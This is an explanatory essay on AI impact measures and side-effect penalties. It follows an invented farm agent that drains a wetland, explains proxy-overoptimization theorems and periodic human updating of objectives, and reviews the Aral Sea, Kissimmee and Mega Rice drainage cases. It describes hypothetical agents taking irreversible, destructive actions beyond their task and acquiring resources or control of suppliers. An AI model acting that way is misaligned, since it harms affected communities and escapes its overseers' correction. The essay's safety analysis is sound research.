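# Impact measures and the hidden value of resources that look idle

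## What is an impact measure, and when does a resource look idle?

An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI agent from changing the world more than its task requires. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because the people who write an agent's objective cannot list everything they want it to leave alone. Natural systems are a hard case for these penalties because much of what a marsh or an aquifer does for people is not on anyone's list.

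Suppose a farming company puts an agent in charge of land beside a town, and the agent's only task is to raise crop output. Part of the land is a peat wetland, which grows nothing the company sells. The agent can raise output by draining the wetland and planting crops there. But the wetland holds back flood water that would otherwise reach the town, and it refills the underground aquifer that supplies the town's wells. It may also do things that nobody has discovered.

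Real peatlands store and filter water, slow peak flows and reduce floods, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Peatlands Assessment* (2022), a survey by 226 contributors. The survey also describes people draining peatlands for farming and forestry. In England, the lowland peat along the rivers of the Norfolk Broads stores water on the natural floodplain, according to the IUCN UK Peatland Programme's *Regulating Water Flow*. The Convention on Wetlands' *Global Wetland Outlook 2025* estimates that wetlands of all types have shrunk by an average of 0.52% a year since 1970.

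But not every wetland protects the town below it. *The role of wetlands in the hydrological cycle* (Bullock and Acreman, 2003) collected 439 published statements from 169 studies. Many described wetlands that reduce floods or recharge groundwater, but many others described wetlands that increase floods or block recharge. *How wetlands affect floods* (Acreman and Holden, 2013) attributed part of the difference to location. Rain-fed wetlands in the uplands tend to generate floods, while those on floodplains have more potential to reduce them. Soil, topography and how wet the ground is before the rain also matter. The wetland in the example lies on a floodplain upstream of the town, over permeable ground. An agent that knew only that the land was a wetland could not predict what draining it would do.

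### How the agent describes the land

The agent in the example uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the side-effects problem in the field's standard terms, which apply easily to the farm.

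A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, including how much wheat stands in each field, how wet the soil is and which ditches are open. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as digging a ditch, sowing a field or doing nothing. After each action the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, here the tonnes of crop it has just harvested. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

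Training favours the policy that collects the most reward over time, so the agent needs some way to compare states by what they lead to. The *value function* does this. For a policy π and a state s it gives the expected sum of all later rewards,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Digging a ditch harvests nothing this month, but it leads to a state with more land under wheat, and that state has a higher value. "Value" in this technical sense means future reward and nothing else. If the reward counts only tonnes of crop, a drained wetland has a high value even in a year when the town floods.

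Many agents also have a *model*, an estimate of how actions change states. With a good model, an agent can predict the effects of a ditch before digging it.

Everything so far depends on the *state representation*, the set of variables the agent uses to describe the world. For example, surveyors commonly count land as peatland only where the peat is at least 20 to 50 cm deep, and UNEP traces these thresholds mainly to farming concerns such as the depth of a plough. Russia has 139 million hectares of peatland with a 30 cm threshold, but more than 368 million with a 10 cm threshold. An agent that used a map drawn with these farming thresholds would have no variable for the shallower peat, and could drain it without registering any change to peatland.

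### Side effects and the penalty

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not require and its objective does not mention. Krakovna and colleagues explain the idea with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Both agents will break something irreversibly unless someone intervenes. The first can walk around the vase and reach point B slightly later, but the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A useful safeguard has to protect the vase and still permit the omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would fail because it would forbid the omelette too.

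An impact measure replaces the ban with a price:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline.

In symbols, R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b). Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that most proposals fit this form and differ in how they define its three parts. The baseline b is the state with which the actual state is compared, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two as a number. Relative reachability, for instance, measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty strength λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the deviation weighs against the task.

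As an invented example, suppose that walking through the vase saves the agent 2 units of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and either breakage counts as a deviation of 1. The agent accepts a breakage whenever the reward it gains exceeds λ times the deviation. With any λ between 2 and 50, the agent therefore breaks the eggs but not the vase, as people want.

The formula has no term for what the task requires. It compares the size of a gain with the size of a change, and it relies on needless damage bringing only small gains. Draining the wetland is a side effect in the same sense as breaking the vase, because the agent could raise crop output by improving the seed or irrigation on its existing fields. But forty new hectares of wheat might bring a gain closer in size to the omelette's. Whether the agent drains the wetland then depends on λ and on the number that d assigns to a drained wetland.

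Lindner and colleagues split the reward a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever its task. Designers can write the task part fairly easily, because the task is the reason they built the agent, but the environment part would have to cover everything else that could go wrong. Penalizing large changes is a coarse approximation of the environment part. This approximation relies on people having already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so that a large change is more likely to harm them than to help. That is plainly true of a living room with a vase in it. It is less clear for the wetland, which nobody arranged, though the town may have grown up where it did because the floods stayed low.

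### Where the idea came from

The difficulty of specifying what an action should leave alone first appeared in logic, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as the frame problem. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with a red object in a house. One rule states that painting an object changes its colour, and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program that reasons strictly from these two rules cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a colour change during the move. The programmer can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but with M actions and N properties that means writing almost M × N extra rules.

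Logicians have more or less solved this technical version by letting a program assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed. Philosophers took up the wider question of how a robot could ever establish that it has traced all the consequences of its actions. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard will update its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and a robot that updates only the facts tied to its goal will miss that.

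The side-effects problem turns this question of prediction into one of instruction, namely what an agent should leave unchanged and how to tell it without a list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test environments for safety problems, judges listing explicit safety constraints to be laborious, brittle and unlikely to generalize well, and cites a 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni as an example of the approach.

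In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) argued that lists also have to grow with the agent's power. A weak spam filter needs few safety clauses, but a very powerful one needs more because it could satisfy its instruction by shutting down the internet. They instead proposed a general penalty, U = u − μR, where u is the ordinary goal, R measures impact and μ plays the same role as λ above. They capped u but not R, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an unlimited impact. One way they suggested to measure R was to track millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They reasoned that an agent could hardly transform the world without disturbing many of them.

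The following year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the problem to a wide audience in machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their example, a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water. A designer who foresees the accident can penalize it, but the robot could also damage many other things in the room, including electrical sockets and walls. They suggested an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment, and warned that it might be very sensitive to how the agent represents the state. A spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on the variables chosen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) still describes the same basic approach in work on side effects, which is to define a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action, and penalize departures from it.

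### Three ways to miss what a resource does

An idle-looking resource is one that does useful work, or may do so later, but appears unused to the decision maker, which can be a company, a ministry or an AI agent. Some things that look idle really are idle, and some upland bogs make floods worse, so appearance alone doesn't show whether a resource is valuable. A decision maker can miss real value for three reasons, and the wetland illustrates all three.

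The objective may omit the resource's value, as it does with the wetland's flood storage. Even if the agent correctly predicts that draining the wetland will flood the town's lower streets every few winters, the prediction won't affect its choice, because the reward counts only tonnes of crop. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others, and that an agent might then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes a similar point with a robot that may observe the scratch it left on a wall but still have no information that scratches are undesirable.

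The agent's model may lack the causal path by which the resource works, as with the aquifer. Suppose the designers did think of the town's wells, and the reward falls sharply if they run low. The agent's state representation includes the water level in each well, and its model includes rainfall and pumping, but no link from the wetland to the aquifer. The agent compares the two plans, predicts the same well levels under both, and drains the wetland, even though its objective correctly accounted for the town's water. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a real case with the same structure. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The objective was sound, but the cars had not been programmed with the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds, which engineers later added.

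Much of the work on impact measures excludes this second kind of failure. Lindner and colleagues, for example, consider only side effects that would still occur if an oracle gave the agent the best possible policy for its reward. That includes flooding the town but not emptying the wells, because the best policy for a reward that counts well water would have kept the wetland.

Finally, the wetland may have a function that nobody has discovered yet. No one can give a present-day example, but peat is a past one. The people who set peat thresholds by the depth of a plough were thinking about farming and hardly considered carbon. UNEP now estimates that peatlands hold up to a third of the world's soil carbon on 3 to 4% of its land. Peat layers also preserve a record of past environments that helps scientists predict the future climate, a use that would have meant little to a farmer draining the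 land.

These categories depend on the decision maker's knowledge, model and reward, so a function can move between them even if the wetland stays the same. If a hydrologist traces water from the wetland to the wells and an engineer adds the link to the agent's model, the model then includes the aquifer's recharge, but the agent will act on it only if the reward also counts well water. An undiscovered function is missing from every model, although the reward may happen to count what it benefits, such as the townspeople's health.

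*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) holds that to avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything in its environment, including the things its reward function is indifferent to. Somebody already has that information about the flood storage and the aquifer, or could get it from a hydrologist. Nobody can provide it for the undiscovered function, so the agent can preserve that function only by leaving the wetland alone for some other reason.

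## Why does an optimizer use up what its objective leaves out?

An agent rewarded only for crops drains a wetland because crops can use the land and water. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimizes a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the outcome highly undesirable. Just before this, in the text reproduced by the research group AI Impacts, Russell says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources because they help it succeed in its task.

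Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a machine given the task of reversing the acidification of the oceans. It does so by a process that uses up oxygen from the air, and people suffocate. A machine clever enough to repair the oceans may well know that people breathe, but its objective contains only the acidity of seawater and leaves out the oxygen, just as the wetland's flood storage was left out.

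Russell's "often" leaves open when this happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find the conditions.

### Crops against wetland

The model describes the world by L numerical attributes, and people's true utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so each improvement uses some of a limited capacity such as land or labour. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. People cannot change the world themselves, so they give a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The robot moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes.

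The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

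The farm needs only two attributes, crops c and wetland w. Suppose that c² + w² ≤ 100, that w cannot fall below 0, and that true utility is c + w. The farm starts at c = 6 and w = 8, which uses all the capacity, and the agent maximizes c alone. If it wastes nothing on the way, it passes through these states:

| Crops c | Wetland w | True utility c + w | Wetland lost per extra unit of crops |
|---|---|---|---|
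| 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | no more crops possible |

People in this example value a unit of wetland as much as a unit of crops, so they gain as long as an extra unit of crops uses up less than one unit of wetland. That stops being true at 7.07 units of crops. The agent continues because its objective leaves out wetland, and the amount of wetland lost per extra unit of crops keeps rising. Going from 9.9 to 10 units of crops uses up 1.41 units of wetland.

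### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes, and the world settles into a final state, then every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.

Suppose the world has settled at the highest proxy score the robot can reach, with some wetland still above its floor. The robot could then remove a little more wetland and use the freed capacity to grow slightly more crops. This new state would be possible and would score higher on the proxy, so the first score was not the highest after all. This contradiction shows that no wetland above the floor can remain.

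Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad. A resource the objective leaves out can be worth less than what replaces it. For example, if people valued a unit of wetland only a tenth as much as a unit of crops, the farm's true utility would rise from 6.8 to 10 as the wetland disappeared.

Theorem 2 identifies when the loss must become serious. It calls optimization *u-costly* if true utility ends at the level u or lower (or, on a path that never settles, keeps coming back down to about that level). The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

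- For every level u, the possible states with true utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own boundary.
- For every level u, every proxy of the kind described above and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor b_k lies below B.

Compactness here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. It guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still convert a little of the omitted attribute into a mentioned one, if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This raises the proxy score above that of every state with utility of at least u, so the new state must have utility below u. A robot that approaches the best possible score therefore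 also ends up with utility below u, whichever algorithm it uses.

The damage in the table stops at 4 units because the constraint is a sum of squares, so pushing w below zero would leave less capacity for crops. Under a different invented constraint, 2ᶜ + 2ʷ ≤ 16, lowering w always makes room for slightly more crops, so the loss has no limit. Suppose the agent starts at c = 3 and w = 3, with a utility of 6, and negative values of w represent land that sends flood water into the town. Crops can never reach 4, however far w falls. If w has a floor of −10, the agent finishes with a utility of about −6. With a floor of −100, it finishes at about −96, having given up 103 units of wetland for less than one unit of crops.

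Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility a small increase adds, divided by the capacity it uses. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then under some technical conditions the states with utility above any given level form a compact set. For example, people who already have plenty of wheat gain little from more of it, and the land best suited to wheat is already planted.

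### Where the assumptions can fail

The proofs hold only if the wetland competes with the crops. Many resources that look idle don't compete with anything the agent is doing. If removing a rock formation under a field would add nothing to the harvest, the objective gives the agent no reason to remove it or to spare it. A resource may even help the crops. If the wetland keeps the neighbouring fields moist in dry summers, and the agent's model includes this, the agent would keep as much wetland as the crops need and drain the rest.

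*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's remark on different grounds. It argues that unconstrained variables are likely to take extreme values only when the agent knows its environment perfectly, which never happens in a real environment. Uncertainty gives some protection when the agent is unsure how draining will affect the harvest, but not when it is unsure only about the flooding, because the reward doesn't count floods.

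Both theorems also assume that the robot optimizes completely. An agent that stopped at c = 8 would leave people exactly as well off as they began, and one that stopped at 7 would leave them slightly better off. A designer might therefore ask for a set harvest instead of the largest one. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that such a target weakens the incentive to seize control, but finds a second incentive behind it. Its example is a system that should make 15 widgets and receives the score −(v − 15)² when it makes v of them. In a world with random disturbances, the expected score is

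E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The system can bring the second term to zero by making 15 widgets on average. The first term still rewards it for making production steadier than it would ever normally be, for instance by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers.

The same happens on the farm. Suppose the target is a harvest of 8, and the existing fields yield 8 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The expected score is −4. If draining the wetland provides reserve fields that cut the standard deviation to 0.5, the expected score improves to −0.25, so the agent drains the wetland even though the average harvest stays the same. Better irrigation might steady the harvest just as well, so a target doesn't always lead the agent to drain the wetland, but it doesn't protect the wetland either.

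The lower limit on w matters as much as how strongly the agent optimizes. If a law kept w at 6 or more, the agent would stop at c = 8 and people would lose nothing compared with the start. Without such a limit, the damage depends on physical facts about the resource, such as whether a drained wetland only stops helping the town or makes its floods worse. The theorems cannot establish these facts for any real place, but records of past drainage and river projects can help.

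### How bad is the loss?

Theorem 2 shows that utility can fall below any level, but it doesn't say which level would be a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* supplies a scale with two reference points. *Baseline value*, V∅, is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the designer's true reward, where the simplest distribution is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

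V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

When η = 0, the condition covers any result no better than the baseline, such as a broken vase. When η = 1, it covers only results no better than the orthogonal value.

The paper calculates both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one place the designer wants to be near and another to avoid. Orthogonal value is 0. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on making. Performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

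A second example uses the building game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time on a city. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain neither a city nor any building the player detests. Orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above what a malicious agent could bring about, as we would expect for an agent that is merely indifferent.

If nothing on the farm changes without the agent, the baseline is 14. Suppose that land arranged without regard to anyone's wishes would be worth 0. The drained farm is worth 10, so it has fallen 4/14 of the way to 0, and the result is about 0.29-catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also plot results relative to a world with no optimization, but they have no second reference point, so they cannot express the loss as a share of what people stood to lose.

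For natural systems, the most useful part of the definition is its explanation of why the baseline is so good. People have been improving the world, but they also evolved in it. The air contains the oxygen they need, although nobody chose the level. Baseline value therefore includes benefits that nobody built, one of which Russell's ocean machine would destroy. It also includes functions of the wetland that nobody has discovered, since losing them would leave people worse off even if nobody could explain why. The definition is for grading outcomes, but work on side effects uses its baselines to constrain what an agent does, so the agent needs something it can measure.

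### Leaving unmentioned attributes alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies, under the added assumption that utility and the constraint are smooth and have diminishing returns. In one, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its initial value, and its proxy is true utility with those attributes fixed at those values. Any gain on the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so the robot no longer overoptimizes.

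On the farm, this robot must hold w at 8. If the farm starts with spare capacity, at c = 4, the robot raises crops to 6, which raises utility from 12 to 14. If the farm starts at c = 6, it has no spare capacity, so the robot can do nothing and people miss the small improvement from 14 to 14.14.

An impact penalty is a softer version of the same rule. Suppose the agent starts at c = 6 and maximizes c − λ|w − 8|. With λ = 0.5, it stops at about c = 8.94 and w = 4.47, where true utility is 13.42, so even a penalty with half the correct weight prevents most of the loss. With λ = 1, the penalty matches the value people place on the wetland, and the agent stops at the state with the highest true utility, 14.14. At λ = 4/3 or higher, it leaves the wetland untouched.

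These results all depend on the agent having w as a variable. To hold an attribute constant, the robot has to observe its current value and predict how each action would change it. The robot doesn't have to know how much people care about the attribute, which helps because designers can often list what a marsh contains more easily than they can say how much each part matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell still consider the requirement difficult to meet, since the set of attributes people value is presumably large and unknown. They note that earlier work on impact tried to avoid this difficulty by limiting changes to the world as a whole.

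With the right measurements, the robot would protect the wetland's flood storage even though the objective omits it. It would still fail to protect the aquifer if its model had no link from the wetland to the wells. A function nobody had discovered would survive only if it depended on things the robot was already holding constant, such as the peat's depth or the water table's height.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) aims for similar behaviour without a fixed rule by proposing machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine will generally act in a "minimally invasive" way, to avoid changing attributes of the world whose value it doesn't know. Like a machine with a fixed rule, it can avoid only the changes it predicts.

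### Updating the objective

The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may be wasteful. It could destroy a huge amount of wetland for a tiny gain in crops before the first check, so the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only to increase a mentioned one. They prove that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, every gain on it raises true utility as long as the world stays close to where it started. The person then has to update the proxy's attributes before the robot changes the world too much.

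At the farm's starting point, the sensitivity of crops is 1/12 and that of wetland is 1/16, so "more crops" is the right instruction for now. Suppose the agent adds one unit of crops between checks. At the first check, c is 7, utility is just over 14.14 and crops are still slightly more sensitive than wetland, so the person changes nothing. By the next check, c is 8, w is 6 and utility is back at 14. The guarantee therefore needs a limit on how fast the agent changes the world, because a faster agent could reach c = 10 before anyone looked.

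In the model, the person can then ask for more wetland and the robot will restore it, because the world can return to an earlier state. Real drainage can be much harder to undo. The method also relies on the person knowing the sensitivities. If nobody has discovered what a wetland does, its sensitivity appears to be low or zero, so the person has no reason to add it to the proxy until the damage is visible.

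Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their best result by combining the two remedies. At each check, the person gives the robot a proxy containing only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades those two off while holding all the others constant. Repeated often enough, this leads to the best possible state for people. The method requires a robot that can observe everything people value and a person who can rank it all correctly at every check.

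## What did past projects destroy by treating nature as unused?

The farm and its town are invented, but governments and companies have made similar choices about a sea, a river, a peat swamp, a gas field and the upper atmosphere. No AI agent took part in these choices. The decision-makers left forecasts, warnings and official reports that show much of what they knew when the damage began.

Sometimes nobody knew about a function, or nobody knew that the project threatened it. In other cases somebody knew, but the people in charge did not take the function into account. And sometimes the people in charge expected the loss, weighed it and went ahead. Their priorities may have been bad, but more information about the function would probably not have changed their minds, because they had already considered its loss.

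### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between today's Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth largest lake in the world. Two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, carried mountain water to it across the desert, and no river flowed out of it. Soviet planners wanted that water to irrigate crops, above all cotton. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* reports that they called cotton "white gold".

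Soviet planners knew the Aral Sea would shrink. *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, a 1988 article in *Science* by the geographer Philip Micklin, reconstructs their reasoning from Soviet publications. A number of experts compared the income from irrigated farming with the sea's tangible economic benefits, such as fish, and concluded that a cubic metre of river water was worth far more on a field than in the sea. Some regarded the sea's reduction to a small brine lake as "both desirable and inevitable". According to National Geographic, water officials often cited the climatologist Aleksandr Voeikov, who had once called the Aral a "useless evaporator".

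The planners dismissed other effects for reasons that turned out to be wrong. They expected the first salts to settle on the exposed seabed to do plants little harm. They thought more toxic sodium salts would follow but would harden into a crust the wind could not lift. Some scientists also claimed that the sea hardly affected the climate beyond its shore, and a few optimists suggested farming the seabed. A small number of scientists warned of serious damage, but the planners ignored them.

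Between 1926 and 1960 the sea gained an average of 63.4 cubic kilometres of water a year from rivers and rain and lost 64.1 to evaporation, so its level barely changed. Between 1970 and 1985 it gained only 22.9 and lost 56.2. Dry years contributed, but Micklin attributes most of the change to irrigation.

Farmers had irrigated the basin for millennia, but irrigation did not measurably reduce the flow into the sea until the 1960s. By 1960 they were watering 5 million hectares and using up about 40 cubic kilometres of water a year. But spring floods were smaller, so the rivers lost less water to floodplains, delta lakes and wild plants, and this saving offset what the farmers used. In the 1960s the saving reached its limit, and further irrigation lowered the sea. A model fitted only to the earlier records would have predicted that another canal would not lower it.

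By 1987 the Aral Sea had lost 40% of its area and 66% of its volume. The fishing fleet had landed 48,000 tonnes in 1957, but by the early 1980s the commercial catch was zero and about 60,000 jobs were lost. No protective salt crust had formed. Satellites began to detect large salt and dust storms in 1975, and Soviet scientists estimated that the wind carried 43 million tonnes of salt off the seabed each year. Eos' *When the Aral Sea Dried Up, Central Asia Became Dustier* describes a later modelling study in which the dry seabed added only about 7% to the region's dust in the 2000s and 2010s, compared with the two decades before. This dust also carries salt and residues of pesticides and fertilizers, so its volume alone is a poor measure of its effect on health.

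Without the Aral Sea to moderate the climate, the growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by an average of ten days, and plantations there had to switch from cotton to rice. In at least this district, the sea had been supporting the planners' own goal of growing cotton, a benefit their calculation left out.

Much later, it came to light that the Aral Sea had also been storing carbon. Lakes bury carbon in their sediments, and when a lake dries out, the buried organic matter decomposes and releases carbon dioxide. In *Drying of the Aral Sea reshapes the anthropogenic carbon inventory*, Marcé, Diaz de-Quijano and colleagues (2026) used sediment cores, gas measurements and satellite images to estimate that the exposed seabed has released 204 million tonnes of carbon since 1960, give or take 53 million. New vegetation has offset less than 1% of this. The release makes the basin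 a net source of carbon rather than the sink it was presumed to be.

Part of the sea has recovered. In August 2005 engineers completed the eight-mile Kok-Aral Dam, which keeps the Syr Darya's water in the northern part. The World Bank's *Saving a Corner of the Aral Sea* (2005) reported salinity there of 23 grams per litre and hopes that it would fall to 10, close to the 1960 level. By July 2026 salinity had fallen to 7.9 grams per litre, the northern sea held 23.5 cubic kilometres of water, and fishermen had caught 4,200 tonnes of fish in six months, according to The Astana Times's *Kazakhstan Steps Up Aral Restoration, Water Infrastructure and Conservation Reforms* (2026). The first phase cost about $86 million, according to the WaterWiki page *Syr Darya Control and Northern Aral Sea Project*. The World Bank's *North Aral Sea Development and Revitalization Project* (2019) proposed a further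 $190 million.

But the northern sea contains only about 2% of the water the whole Aral held in 1960, and the dam deprives the south of river water. ESA's *The shrinking Aral Sea* (2025) describes the eastern basin as virtually dry and predicts that the rest of the south will dry up too. Neumann's *Reflooding the Aral Sea could prevent massive CO₂ emissions* reports an estimate by Marcé's team that spending about $9.7 billion on better water management could restore around half of the 1960 surface. That would keep some of the remaining carbon in the ground, but the 204 million tonnes are already in the atmosphere.

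### The Kissimmee River

The Kissimmee River in central Florida wound for 103 miles through a floodplain up to two miles wide, which stayed under water for long periods after heavy seasonal rain. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Kissimmee River Restoration Project*, the flooding affected people so severely that Florida officials asked Congress for help. In 1954 Congress authorized work to get rid of the flood water, and between 1962 and 1971 engineers replaced the river with a canal 56 miles long, 30 feet deep and about 300 feet wide, according to the South Florida Water Management District.

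The long floods that the engineers set out to end had kept the marsh alive. The canal carried water away quickly and six control structures held its level steady, so the river no longer rose over its banks. The floodplain dried out, and water stopped flowing through the old bends. The Society for Ecological Restoration's *Kissimmee River Restoration Project*, citing the Corps, estimates that engineers drained, buried or otherwise converted about 21,000 acres of marsh, while Florida Sportsman (2011) puts the loss at 31,000. The magazine also reports that wintering waterfowl declined by more than 90%. The floodplain had also stored and filtered water, and the Everglades Foundation counts the loss of both functions among the canal's unintended consequences.

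The damage, at least to wildlife, was foreseeable. In 1959, while engineers were still designing the canal, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service produced a detailed report on the plan and the basin's wildlife. According to Florida Sportsman, some experts had warned that the marsh would dry up. A local newspaper greeted the work in 1963 with the headline "A River Is Tamed".

Restoration began in 1999, and construction ended in July 2021. Engineers filled in nearly 22 miles of the canal, removed two control structures and reconnected the old channel. Much of the old river was still there, and they could refill the canal with the sand and shell dug from it, which still lay in mounds alongside. They also had to keep the flood protection people relied on, so the plan included acquiring more than 100,000 acres that higher water would affect, as Koebel, Bousquin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Kissimmee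 River Restoration and Other Kissimmee Basin Initiatives*. Published totals for the restoration range from about $800 million to nearly $1 billion, compared with about $35 million for the canal, before adjusting for inflation.

Wading birds recovered on the restored floodplain before the flooding did. Koebel and colleagues counted a three-year average of 54.0 wading birds per square kilometre, against a target of 30.6. Broadleaf marsh, the most typical vegetation of the old floodplain, needs at least a foot of water for about 210 days a year. The restored floodplain never met that standard between 2001 and 2023, and in 2023 it was that deep for only 54 days. Broadleaf marsh shrank between 2015 and 2020, and exotic grasses have taken over much of the wet prairie. In September 2022, oxygen in the water fell so low that observers found dead fish.

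The water managers planned to raise the upstream lakes in stages between 2024 and 2026, to store enough water for longer floods. Some of the old river remains outside the project, including Paradise Run, a stretch near Lake Okeechobee that the canal cuts off. Audubon (2026) was still campaigning to reconnect it in spring 2026. The damage to the Kissimmee has proved more reversible than the damage to most of the Aral, but fifty years after the canal opened, the water managers were still trying to reproduce the timing of the old floods.

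### Indonesia's Mega Rice Project

Indonesia's President Suharto wanted the country to grow all its own rice. In 1995 he ordered about a million hectares in Central Kalimantan, on Borneo, to be converted to rice fields. Much of the land was peat swamp forest. The plan was to settle up to 316,000 families there. Over about two years, loggers cleared forest and contractors dug some 4,600 kilometres of canals.

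Peat is dead plant matter that has not fully decayed because water keeps the air out. In a swamp forest it can be more than 15 metres deep, and the water keeps its carbon out of the atmosphere. When a canal lowers the water table, air enters the peat and microbes break it down, releasing carbon dioxide. The ground sinks as it loses water and material. In a dry season, the upper layers can also catch fire and smoulder below the surface.

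In September 1995, before the decree, delegates to a peatland conference in the provincial capital warned that inappropriate conversion could bring both economic failure and environmental damage. Their statement is reproduced in *Indonesian 1,000,000 has Peat Forest Mega-Project*. Officials also knew how to study such a plan. Asian Wetland Bureau's *Environmental Impact Assessment, Integrated Swamps Development Project* (1992) had assessed a project in three other provinces for the government's own swamp directorate. The government went ahead with the Mega Rice Project without any such assessment, which Down to Earth's *Problems at Kalimantan peat project* (1996) criticized at the time. According to Inside Indonesia's *Kalimantan's peatland disaster*, Suharto expected foreign donors to refuse to fund the project and paid for it largely from a domestic fund meant for replanting forests.

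In May 1998 Theodore Herman, a water engineer at the World Bank, spent two days at the site at the invitation of Indonesia's public works minister. The campaigning newsletter Down to Earth quotes his findings at length in *Bank report on chaos at Kalimantan Project* (1998). He found that almost all the main canals ran over deep or medium peat, and warned that the peat beside them would sink, spoiling the drainage and raising the risk of fire. The government had spent at least 1.5 trillion rupiah without comparing the project's benefits with its costs, and Herman thought the major canals might have to be filled in.

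The land produced little rice. Roughly 40,000 farmers from Java and Bali received 2.5 hectares each, but the peat was acidic and poor in nutrients, and few of them harvested much, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Carbon Bomb*. The farm in the earlier example replaced wetland but did produce wheat, whereas the planners in Kalimantan misjudged how much rice the land would produce as well as the project's side effects.

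During the severe drought of 1997, fires spread through drained and logged peatland. Susan Page and colleagues examined 2.5 million hectares of Central Kalimantan, including the project area. They reported in *Nature* in 2002 that about a third of the study area had burned and that the burning peat alone had released between 190 and 230 million tonnes of carbon. That is close to what the bed of the Aral Sea lost in six decades. Drought, fires set to clear land, and the canals all contributed to the loss in Kalimantan.

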